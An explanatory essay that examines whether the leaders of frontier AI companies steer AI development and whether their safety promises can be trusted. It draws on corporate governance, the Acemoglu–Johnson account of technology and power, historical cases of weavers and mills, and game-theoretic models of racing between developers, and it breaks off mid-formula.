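# Do technology elites steer AI, and can their safety promises be trusted?

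## AI developers and what they have promised

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and nearly all of them have publicly promised to do it safely. Sceptics argue that a narrow group of firms and leaders decides, in its own interest, which technologies everyone else will live with, so its safety promises deserve little trust. This argument is older than AI. Others think it overestimates the leaders' power, because competitors, customers and the course of scientific discovery leave them little choice. Still others think a promise can be worth having even if a company made it for selfish reasons. Much of the disagreement depends on who runs these companies and what exactly they promised.

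### The companies and who controls them

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A White House meeting on 29 September 2026 gives a fair idea of which companies these are. The people who signed a safety accord with President Trump that day were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of his rocket company SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

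OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Nvidia trains some models but mostly sells chips to the other companies. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but their roles as part-owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, matter at least as much. China also has capable developers, but American companies made most of the promises in dispute.

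These companies differ in legal form, which determines whose interests their directors must consider. An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors. The directors must run the company for the shareholders' benefit, though courts give directors wide latitude in judging what that is. Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary companies. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a lot of money but cannot pay profits to private owners, and its board must pursue the purpose in its charter under the supervision of a state attorney general.

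A public benefit corporation falls somewhere in between. It can pay dividends to its shareholders, but its directors must weigh profit against other interests. Anthropic is one. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not fix how much weight each gets, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over how the directors strike the balance.

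OpenAI combines two of these forms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation holds 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Although it is a nonprofit, the Foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success. Its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it provided about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

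Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and its chair runs a global health charity. Under the plan in the S-1, Anthropic issues the co-founders a single share just before it completes its stock market listing, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else shareholders decide. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share carries a right to profits. The public can buy ordinary voting shares, but Lichtenberg, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares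 with no vote, except where the law requires one.

By Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, and 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, so the seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. The special share would nonetheless give them a bare majority of the votes, which they would keep even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. The share lapses only when fewer than three of them remain in the entity that holds it.

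It is less clear what would happen if the founders and the trust disagreed. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company, and that they can overrule the trust together with the employees, who get a limited voting share of their own. If he is right, the trust has a real majority on the board, but its control depends on the founders and employees not joining to overrule it.

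Barmann reported in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) that Anthropic had set its stock market listing for 19 November 2026, and that OpenAI had postponed its own, probably until 2027. Founders can keep control after a listing, because companies often go public with more than one class of stock, which lets a small group keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did this. Meta has long had such shares, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through them. A company's legal form is therefore a poor guide to who makes its decisions. Legal form determines what directors must take into account, but one person with enough votes can choose the directors, even at an ordinary company.

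### The promises

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep. The accord of September 2026 is an example. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its contents to reporters as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

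Many of the other promises are in *safety frameworks*. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it says it will apply. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its framework's "critical" level of risk if it cannot reduce that risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including lesser-known developers such as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

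Every safety framework started as a voluntary commitment, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Each company still drafts its own framework and sets the thresholds in it, so it largely chooses what to promise.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains the first set of promises. METR's survey covers the frameworks and the Seoul summit, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the latest accord.

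- 21 July 2023, White House commitments: seven companies make eight promises, including security testing before release, partly by independent experts.
- September 2023, first safety framework: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI follows in December with its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024, Seoul commitments: sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more join later.
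- 29 September 2026, White House accord: six companies sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and outside audits.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both White House documents. Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection signed only in 2023, and Nvidia and xAI only in 2026. The 2026 document is narrower, dealing with how a company oversees its own models and who checks that it does. In 2023 the companies also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, to study bias and threats to privacy, and to build systems that address problems such as cancer and climate change.

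### Three claims that often run together

The sceptics' argument is about an *elite* made up of the founders, executives and major investors of leading AI firms, and the officials closest to them. Many of its members attended the lunch that accompanied the September accord. The seating chart that President Trump posted showed Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right and Musk on his left.

*Steering* AI means having a decisive effect, not just some influence, on which AI systems companies build, how fast, and for whose benefit. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The decision plainly affected what OpenAI's customers could use that week, but it amounts to steering only if it changed the course of AI in some lasting way. It would not have done so if a rival was about to release something equivalent.

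With those terms in hand, the argument breaks into three claims:

1. Elites have great influence over AI.
2. They use that influence for their own benefit.
3. Their safety promises are therefore unreliable.

Each claim can be true without the next, but people on both sides move from the first to the third in a single sentence.

Influential people do not always act in their own interest. They can use their power for other people, or use it badly without gaining anything. The Anthropic founders' special share would give them control but no claim on profits, and they have promised to give away most of their wealth. This hardly proves that they are public-spirited, since the fifth they would keep is still a large fortune, and people also want power and reputation. But it does mean we cannot learn what they use their votes for by counting them. The motives of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,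 are similarly unclear. In June 2026, alongside the news that OpenAI had filed to go public, Altman published a long post arguing against control of AI by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). The post could be sincere, good publicity for a share sale, or both, but Altman's influence is clear in any case.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry's influence bends regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines from 1938 and for four decades admitted no new carrier to the major interstate routes, to the benefit of the airlines already flying them. Trump said that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the September accord. This shows that the companies have access to the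 president, but it would be capture only if the oversight then served them at the public's expense.

Even if the elite acts for its own benefit, its promises could still be reliable, because breaking a promise can be expensive. An airline that cares only about profit has good reason to maintain its planes. Trump relied on this reasoning when defending the accord: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." The argument has some merit. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. A selfish company will keep a promise as long as it expects keeping it to cost less than breaking it. The third claim therefore needs a further premise, that safety promises usually cost more to keep than to break, which one would have to show case by case.

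The third claim can also be true when the first two are false. A developer's leaders might mean every word of a promise but believe that a less careful rival will overtake them if they slow down. They may well abandon the promise, and neither greed nor great power would explain it. If anything, they have too little power over their rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing in roughly this way. The company has called for developers to slow the most advanced work, but on Mowshowitz's reading it will not do so alone and wants the whole industry to move together. So a broken promise is not by itself evidence of a self-serving elite, and even a successful defence of the leaders' motives would not show that anyone can rely on their promises.

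## The view that a small elite chooses the direction of AI

People who distrust the leaders of AI companies often start from an argument about technology in general. The best-known recent version is in *Power and Progress*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023). They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for their work on how institutions affect prosperity.

They dispute an idea they call the productivity bandwagon, which holds that better technology makes workers more productive, so sooner or later everybody's wages rise. They accept that people today are far better off than their ancestors and that science had a lot to do with it, but they object to the "sooner or later". Johnson told Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, that "eventually" took 120 years in the Industrial Revolution, and that in the 1840s six-year-olds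 were still pushing coal carts underground with their heads. Conditions then improved, in their view, because people organised and forced the improvement.

The argument has four premises:

1. A technology can develop in several directions, which benefit different people.
2. People with power and persuasive standing choose among those directions.
3. They choose according to their own vision and interests.
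4. The gains spread only when other groups are strong enough to push back.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that a few technology leaders are steering AI towards replacing workers and monitoring people, when it could make workers more useful. Safety frameworks don't address this danger. Acemoglu told Viswanath that talk of killer robots and existential risk is as unhelpful as blind optimism. If he is right, a company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still take AI in the direction he objects to.

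### One technology, several paths

Cotton spinning in the 1770s is a small example of a technology that could develop in more than one direction. Two machines used for it differed in who could own them and how they affected the value of a spinner's work. The spinning jenny fit in a cottage and multiplied what a spinner could do, while the water-frame needed a factory and replaced the spinner's skill. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes spinners who complained to a parliamentary committee that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor" while the rich had the factory machines.

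Economists use the term *directed technical change* for the idea that inventors and firms work on whichever kind of technology they expect to bring the best return. Prices, taxes, laws and beliefs then affect which kind of technology a society gets, as well as how much. In the following toy example, with invented numbers, a firm can build one of two AI products.

| Toy example | Gain to the firm | Gain to society, firm included |
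|---|---|---|
| Automation that replaces workers | 10 | 4 |
| Tools that assist workers | 8 | 12 |

The firm builds the automation because it would gain 10 from that and only 8 from the tools. People outside the firm lose 6 from the automation, mostly in wages, but would gain 4 from the tools, so society as a whole would be better off by 8 with the tools. The firm only has to leave other people's wages out of its calculation to make this choice, and nobody there has to be wicked or even mistaken. A tax of 3 on automation would change the decision, and so might a union that could make it expensive to replace its members.

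Workers can lose when their employer becomes more productive, because an employer hires another worker only if that worker adds more to output than the wage. This added output, which economists call marginal productivity, can fall while average output per worker rises. For example, a warehouse that replaces nine of its ten packers with machines has very high output per packer but no reason to hire a second one. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can still help workers if it cuts costs so much that the firm, or another industry, expands and hires. They put more weight on technology that creates new tasks for workers.

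So far the example needs only self-interest. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, the paper based on his Nobel lecture, adds the beliefs of the people who choose. In his model, developers pick a number α between 0 and 1, which measures how much production relies on capital rather than labour. They pick it to maximise

Y − BΓ(α), where B = B̄(1 − κ)(1 − η).

Y is the economy's output. Γ(α) is the cost of developing technology of that kind, and B̄ is a constant that scales it. κ and η stand for distortions. κ is a subsidy to capital-intensive technology, such as a tax break for buying machines, and η represents the "different priorities or visions of researchers". If η is 0.5, developers behave as though the technology cost half as much as it does. Where more automated technology also costs more to develop, they will choose too much of it.

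Acemoglu argues that when one group gains power, technology shifts in its favour, but the economy as a whole does not usually become less productive. A mistaken vision can make it less productive, for instance if companies replace people with machines that do the job worse. He and Johnson call this "so-so automation" and give the example of supermarket self-checkouts, where customers do the cashier's work. They expected much of AI to be like that, and said it could not perform essential tasks involving social interaction, adaptation, flexibility and communication (MIT News, 2023). AI systems have since become much better at such tasks, which weakens this part of the case. The worry about who gets the gains remains, because a machine that does a job well replaces the worker more completely.

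There is solid work on the effects of automation. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50–70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to its uneven impact on different groups of workers. There is also some evidence that managers' ideas matter. With Alex He and Daniel le Maire, Acemoglu studied chief executives from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that those with business degrees did not raise productivity, exports or investment, but did reduce wage growth and labour's share of income. That finding concerns how firms divide their revenue, not which technologies they build. Acemoglu does not estimate η, so his model shows how a vision could influence technology but not by how much.

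The toy example also does not show that an elite steers AI, because any profit-seeking firm with those payoffs would build the automation, whoever ran it. For a small group to be choosing the direction, it must either set the payoffs, for example by lobbying over taxes and laws, or have members with enough freedom from competitors and customers to follow their own vision.

### Peasants and weavers

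The rest of the argument is mostly historical. Medieval European farmers got better ploughs and crop rotation, more horses and much better mills. Acemoglu and Johnson maintain that peasants, who made up close to 90% of the population, gained almost nothing from these improvements. According to MIT News, peasants in England had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300, and life expectancy stayed around 25 years. Nobles and churchmen took the extra output and spent part of it on cathedrals, each of which Johnson calls "a symbol of despair and expropriation".

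The lords managed this partly by controlling the mills. A lord could often require his tenants to grind their grain at his mill, and he kept a share of it as a fee. Jocelin of Brakelond, a monk at Bury St Edmunds, recorded that a churchman named Herbert built his own windmill around 1191. Herbert argued that the wind was free for anyone to use. The abbot, Samson, whose own mills stood to lose customers, was furious and sent men to tear it down, but Herbert had his servants dismantle it before they arrived. Although the windmill would have ground the same flour for either man, the abbot had the authority to decide who could profit from it.

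The figures for peasants' wealth are harder to interpret. England's population at least doubled over those two centuries, and with more people living off much the same land, peasants would have stayed poor even if their lords had taken no more than before. So better tools did not guarantee that peasants lived better, but it is uncertain how much the lords were to blame.

The British cotton industry left much better records. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795 with the newest machines. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by people working at home on handlooms, and from about 1780 to 1800 these weavers did very well. By one account they earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many former spinners became weavers, and economists came to believe that machinery would be just as painless everywhere. As late as 1819 David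 Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor".

By then factories were installing power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) take their wage figures mainly from a series that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence a week, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver's wage had fallen to 99, below the factory wage, which had stayed at around 120.

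Weavers could also buy less food. A parliamentary committee of 1835 worked out how much a weaver's weekly income would have bought. In 1797–1804 that income was nearly 27 shillings, enough for 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat. The average of those four amounts was 281 pounds, and by 1818–1825 it had dropped to 103.

These numbers warrant caution. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so incomes varied a great deal, and some weavers probably made up part of the loss by working longer. Weavers also had a motive to exaggerate, because the committee sat in response to their petitions for help. But people with no sympathy for the weavers gave similar accounts, and Acemoglu and Johnson regard the collapse as beyond dispute.

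Most handloom weavers had no better job to move to. In 1820 there were some 240,000 of them, while the cotton factories employed only about 10,000 people in weaving. The law prevented workers from bargaining together, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform, and troops broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo, who by then sat on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws, changed his mind and in 1821 added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machinery could hurt workers.

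By 1820 the weavers had already lost nearly three-fifths of their money wage, but power looms were still fairly rare. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and most of the growth came later, with at least 100,000 in use by 1833. The loom is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole loss. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, and the boom had drawn in thousands of newcomers, who had no union and no vote when the price of their work fell. On these figures, the weavers' weakness explains at least as much of the loss as the loom does. The case therefore supports the premise about pushing back better than the premise about choosing technologies.

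No small group of men chose the power loom for Britain. Cotton was a highly competitive industry. Richard Arkwright became very rich from spinning machinery, while Samuel Crompton, who invented the best of the early machines, died poor. The mill owners shared interests but ran many separate firms, so they were a looser elite than the handful of people who run today's frontier AI developers.

Life did improve for workers widely after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson credit elections, trade unions and labour laws, together with new American technology that made workers more productive. They see the same combination in the United States after the Second World War, when strong unions accepted new machines but insisted that employers train their members to use them. Seabright (2024) objects that a technology can sometimes shift the balance of power by itself. Barthold (2023), in *Power and Progress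 Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, complains that the book attributes the wishes of progressive intellectuals to ordinary people.

### How a leader's vision gains authority

Technology leaders mostly have to persuade people, whereas an abbot could send men to pull down a windmill. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans says the most interesting part of *Power and Progress* is its account of how power arises from persuasion.

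One of the book's cases is the Panama Canal. Ferdinand de Lesseps had built the Suez Canal, and his fame helped him persuade an 1879 congress in Paris to back a canal at Panama without locks, although some engineers warned that the terrain made it impractical. French investors funded it. About 20,000 people died, mostly of disease, and the company collapsed in 1889. De Lesseps had a vision and a record that made people believe in it, and nobody was in a position to stop him. Greed is a poor explanation for the disaster, since the scheme ruined him too.

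In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, Acemoglu and Johnson call the technology industry's equivalent the "AI illusion", a belief that men of genius are working for the common good and that many important decisions are too complex for everyone else. They connect it with a habit of acting first and asking later. Facebook, for example, once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week without their permission, to find out how their friends' emotions affected them.

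Acemoglu makes a related point about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks the belief that AGI is possible and desirable comes partly from scientific progress and partly from an opinion about whom machines should replace and whom they should favour.

Scholars of science and society call a vision with this kind of standing a *sociotechnical imaginary*, meaning a publicly promoted and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of how the United States and South Korea approached nuclear power. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a judgement about what people should want. Much of its influence depends on who promotes it, since the same essay would carry little weight from an anonymous blogger.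 Promoting an imaginary can also help bring it about, by attracting money, talent and official goodwill to its promoters. Once enough people accept it, they stop discussing the alternatives, even though nobody has argued against them.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks for this process in two essays from the autumn of 2024. *The Intelligence Age*, by Altman, is about a thousand words of confident prophecy. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, runs to about ten thousand and hedges far more. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

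- *Self-exemption*: the author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to foresee the cure of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman merely grants that AI will not be "an entirely positive story" before moving on to the benefits.
- *Teleological naturalisation*: the author presents AI as the next stage of history and leaves out the decisions and investments behind it. Altman proceeds from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of contested research to "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that AI will bring humanity faster to the democracy and rule of law towards which it was already heading.
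- *Qualified acknowledgement*: the author admits a risk or a limit, but the conclusion stays as optimistic as before. Altman concedes that jobs will change and has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- *Implicit indispensability*: neither author mentions competitors, revenue or investors, yet the future they describe needs companies like theirs. The word "we" slides from humanity to the firm and back.

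Barkett does not accuse either man of bad faith. Altman and Amodei lead rival companies with different cultures and had good reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that the shared pattern comes at least partly from their position. Firms at the frontier, with huge sums at stake and little regulation, need a story that makes their authority seem natural. This is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders choose the direction of AI, because if a leader's vision comes from the position, replacing the leader would change little.

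The evidence is also thin. Barkett compares two texts and has no data on readers, so the study cannot show whether anyone believed the essays, let alone whether they influenced a government or an investor. Barkett acknowledges this, calling the essays attempts at establishing an imaginary. The study also has no comparison group, and an essay by a solar-power executive or a cancer researcher might well make the same four moves. It is hard to think of an optimistic essay about AI that would have failed the test, because an author who admits risks is counted as making a qualified acknowledgement and one who ignores them is counted as a prophet. Some of Amodei's hedges deserve more credit than they get. He writes that humanity was heading for democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which is a weaker claim than saying it was destined to get there.

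### Ideology and empire

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the leaders' vision to seven overlapping movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a hope of transforming humanity through technology and filling the future with superior minds, and that this hope descends from twentieth-century eugenics. People from these circles founded or funded several leading AI companies. On this account, the goal of AGI came from a wealthy subculture rather than from public demand.

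Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. A system meant to do anything for anyone has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres doubt that a company can show it to be safe. They would rather developers build tools for particular tasks.

The personal and financial links are documented, but they do not establish that the ideology sets the direction of AI. Where an idea came from does not explain why people hold it today, and the movements in the bundle disagree sharply about what to do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifestos about AI. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long central to the rationalist movement, wants the world to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. In another, the investor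 Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible and regards regulation as a threat. If the movements that inspired AI developers also produced some of the loudest calls to stop, their ideas alone cannot explain why development continues.

The third manifesto is from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat it as an imaginary too, because it has its own picture of a good future, in which communities help design technology and can refuse it. Anyone who analyses the companies' vision as a bid for influence has to accept the same analysis of the critics' vision. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, but this point does not need a large sample.

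For *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, including many current and former employees of OpenAI. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that were not theirs, relied on cheap labour and justified both as a civilising mission. In her account, the AI companies took the work of writers and artists, and their cheap labour included Kenyans who earned a few dollars an hour or less to read descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products.

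OpenAI bet early that the quickest way to better AI was to train ever larger models on ever more data and chips, and its rivals followed. Hao's most important claim about steering is that this was one option among several and that a few people picked it. She describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as an example of another way to build AI. It developed speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers had agreed to provide.

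Reporting like this can establish who made a decision and what they said about it at the time, but what would have happened otherwise is much harder to establish. OpenAI's rivals may have followed because its leaders were persuasive, or because larger models worked better. One episode in the book also complicates the idea that nobody can check these leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Altman clearly had great power, but much of it depended on the support of employees, who could have withheld it.

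### Where evidence gives way to interpretation

The premise that technology can take several directions has the best support, and the clearest modern case comes from medicine. In the late 1980s there was very little research into treatments for AIDS. Activists organised and demanded more, and Acemoglu and Johnson recount that politicians and some leading scientists resisted at first, then gave way. Millions of dollars went into research, and by the late 1990s doctors had drugs that slowed the disease. The activists had no political office or capital, so the case also suggests that outsiders can change a technology's course.

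How far this applies to general-purpose AI is less certain. A spinning machine suited either the cottage or the factory, but not both, while a model that can help an accountant can often also replace one. Developers still choose what to train their models for and how to sell them, but the businesses that use the models may make much of the choice between assisting workers and replacing them.

Much evidence suggests that pushing back helps spread the gains from technology, but the premise that gains spread only when people push back is too strong. In Britain, workers gained votes and unions in the same decades that railways and other new industries created new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson think that shared prosperity needs both the right technology and enough worker power. A few national histories are not enough to separate these two causes, let alone show that gains never spread without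 a struggle.

The claim that leaders choose the direction of AI, guided by their own vision, is mostly interpretation. We can learn from essays and interviews what the leaders hope for, but not how much those hopes change what the industry builds. Acemoglu himself writes that there is "very little work on the political economy of technology choices". A good test would be a case in which a leader's vision conflicted with profit. The essays by Altman and Amodei cannot provide one, because their companies would do extremely well in the future they hope for.

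## The view that competition leaves leaders little choice

Perhaps a leader's vision rarely conflicts with profit because leaders who would sacrifice profit don't last at the leading AI companies. Some people think that rivalry between companies, backed by rivalry between states, drives AI development. In their view, Altman, Amodei and the others make real decisions, but anyone else in those jobs would face the same competitors and investors and would make similar ones. Critics of the elite could then be right about the harms but wrong to think that replacing the leaders would change much.

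### Competition and the spread of technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed a general version of this idea in his doctoral thesis. The thesis joined an old dispute over *technological determinism*, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society whether or not people want it to. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as an agent, with humans having little control over it. Later scholars studied how people had designed particular things, such as the bicycle, and found competing visions and dead ends, but no sign that technology was directing its own development. By the time Dafoe was a graduate student, his department regarded determinism as a straw man that no serious person believed, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025.

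Dafoe thinks each camp is right at its own scale. People make choices within a workshop or a company, but patterns that nobody chose appear over decades and across continents. He explains these patterns by selection. To the old saying that technology merely opens a door, he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a group can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second.

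Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms. Dafoe overstates the result when he says that Japan lost the technology, since some gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, but Japanese weapons did fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open the country to trade, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government set about learning Western industry. Japan had been free to neglect guns only while distance protected it from stronger powers. An AI developer with a long lead has some of the same protection, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind has very little.

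Competition took two centuries to force Japan to change, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a company could spend another six months testing a model. Dafoe's argument is about which technologies win in the long run, but steering also includes how fast companies build them. Even a delay that is short by historical standards could matter a great deal for safety.

Dafoe does not think that leaders are interchangeable, either. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and "the very character of key individuals", and that he joined DeepMind partly to advise two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. As an employee, he has reasons to think well of them, but his position is consistent, because competition can rule out most courses of action and still leave a few that differ in important ways.

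### Who can afford to stay at the frontier

A more specific argument is that developers' need for money limits their choices. Training a frontier model costs far more than founders or charities can usually pay, so developers depend on investors and on the cloud companies that own the chips. These backers want a return and could fund another developer instead. A company that seemed willing to shelve a finished model for safety, even when the risk of lawsuits didn't justify it, would look like a bad investment. Even a developer founded to promote safety must therefore behave much like one founded for profit, or fall behind and lose the influence it hoped to have. Companies would end up looking alike even if nobody were greedy, because those that didn't seek profit would drop out.

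The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman fits this account. The employees who threatened to leave could go to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him.

But the argument doesn't hold for every developer. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising profits, and Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta let him spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints. A company with that much protection from financial pressure can afford some caution if its leaders want it.

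### A game with two companies

A small game makes the argument more exact. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to be cautious or to race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that company, judged by everything its leaders care about, including money.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
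| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both were cautious. This is a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party does better by defecting although all would gain from cooperating. Exchanging promises would not help, because A gains by racing whether or not it believes B's promise.

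If a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races, a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, and two racers each get nothing. Each company then does better by being cautious, whether its rival is cautious (3 rather than 2) or races (1 rather than 0). Both are therefore cautious, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The penalty changes the companies' behavior without changing their leaders or the leaders' motives, so the example appeals to people who would rather change the rules than replace the chief executives.

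But the payoffs depend on what the leaders care about. If there is no penalty, but the leaders of both companies dread a race so much that racing against a cautious rival is worth only 2 to them instead of 4, each company does best by matching the other. This assumes that the payoff when both race stays at 2, because holding back would not remove the danger once a rival is racing. If its rival is cautious, a company gets 3 from caution and 2 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. Mutual caution and mutual racing are now both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the companies trust each other to hold back.

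If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from caution is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. The payoff from racing is 2 whatever B does, so A should be cautious when *p* is more than one half. If A dreaded a race less, so that the lone racer's payoff fell only to 2.5, A should be cautious only when *p* is more than two-thirds. Leaders who dread a race more therefore need less trust in each other to choose caution.

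The original game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and this one is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, models races for more capable AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt.

So motives still matter, but one company's good motives are not enough. If only A's leaders dread a race, B can still get 4 by racing alone, so B races whatever A does. A's best reply is to race too. Each gets 2, as two ruthless companies would, and an outsider who saw only the result could not tell that A had been reluctant. Replacing A's leaders would not change the result, but replacing B's with people who also dread a race would make mutual caution possible, though not certain.

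### When selfish companies slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies may slow down even if they care only about profit. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only *equilibrium*, a pattern that neither firm gains by departing from. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or match the pace of safety research, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

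How high the risk has to be is the awkward part. Two evenly matched firms that start level with safety get no more from racing than from keeping to the safe pace when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

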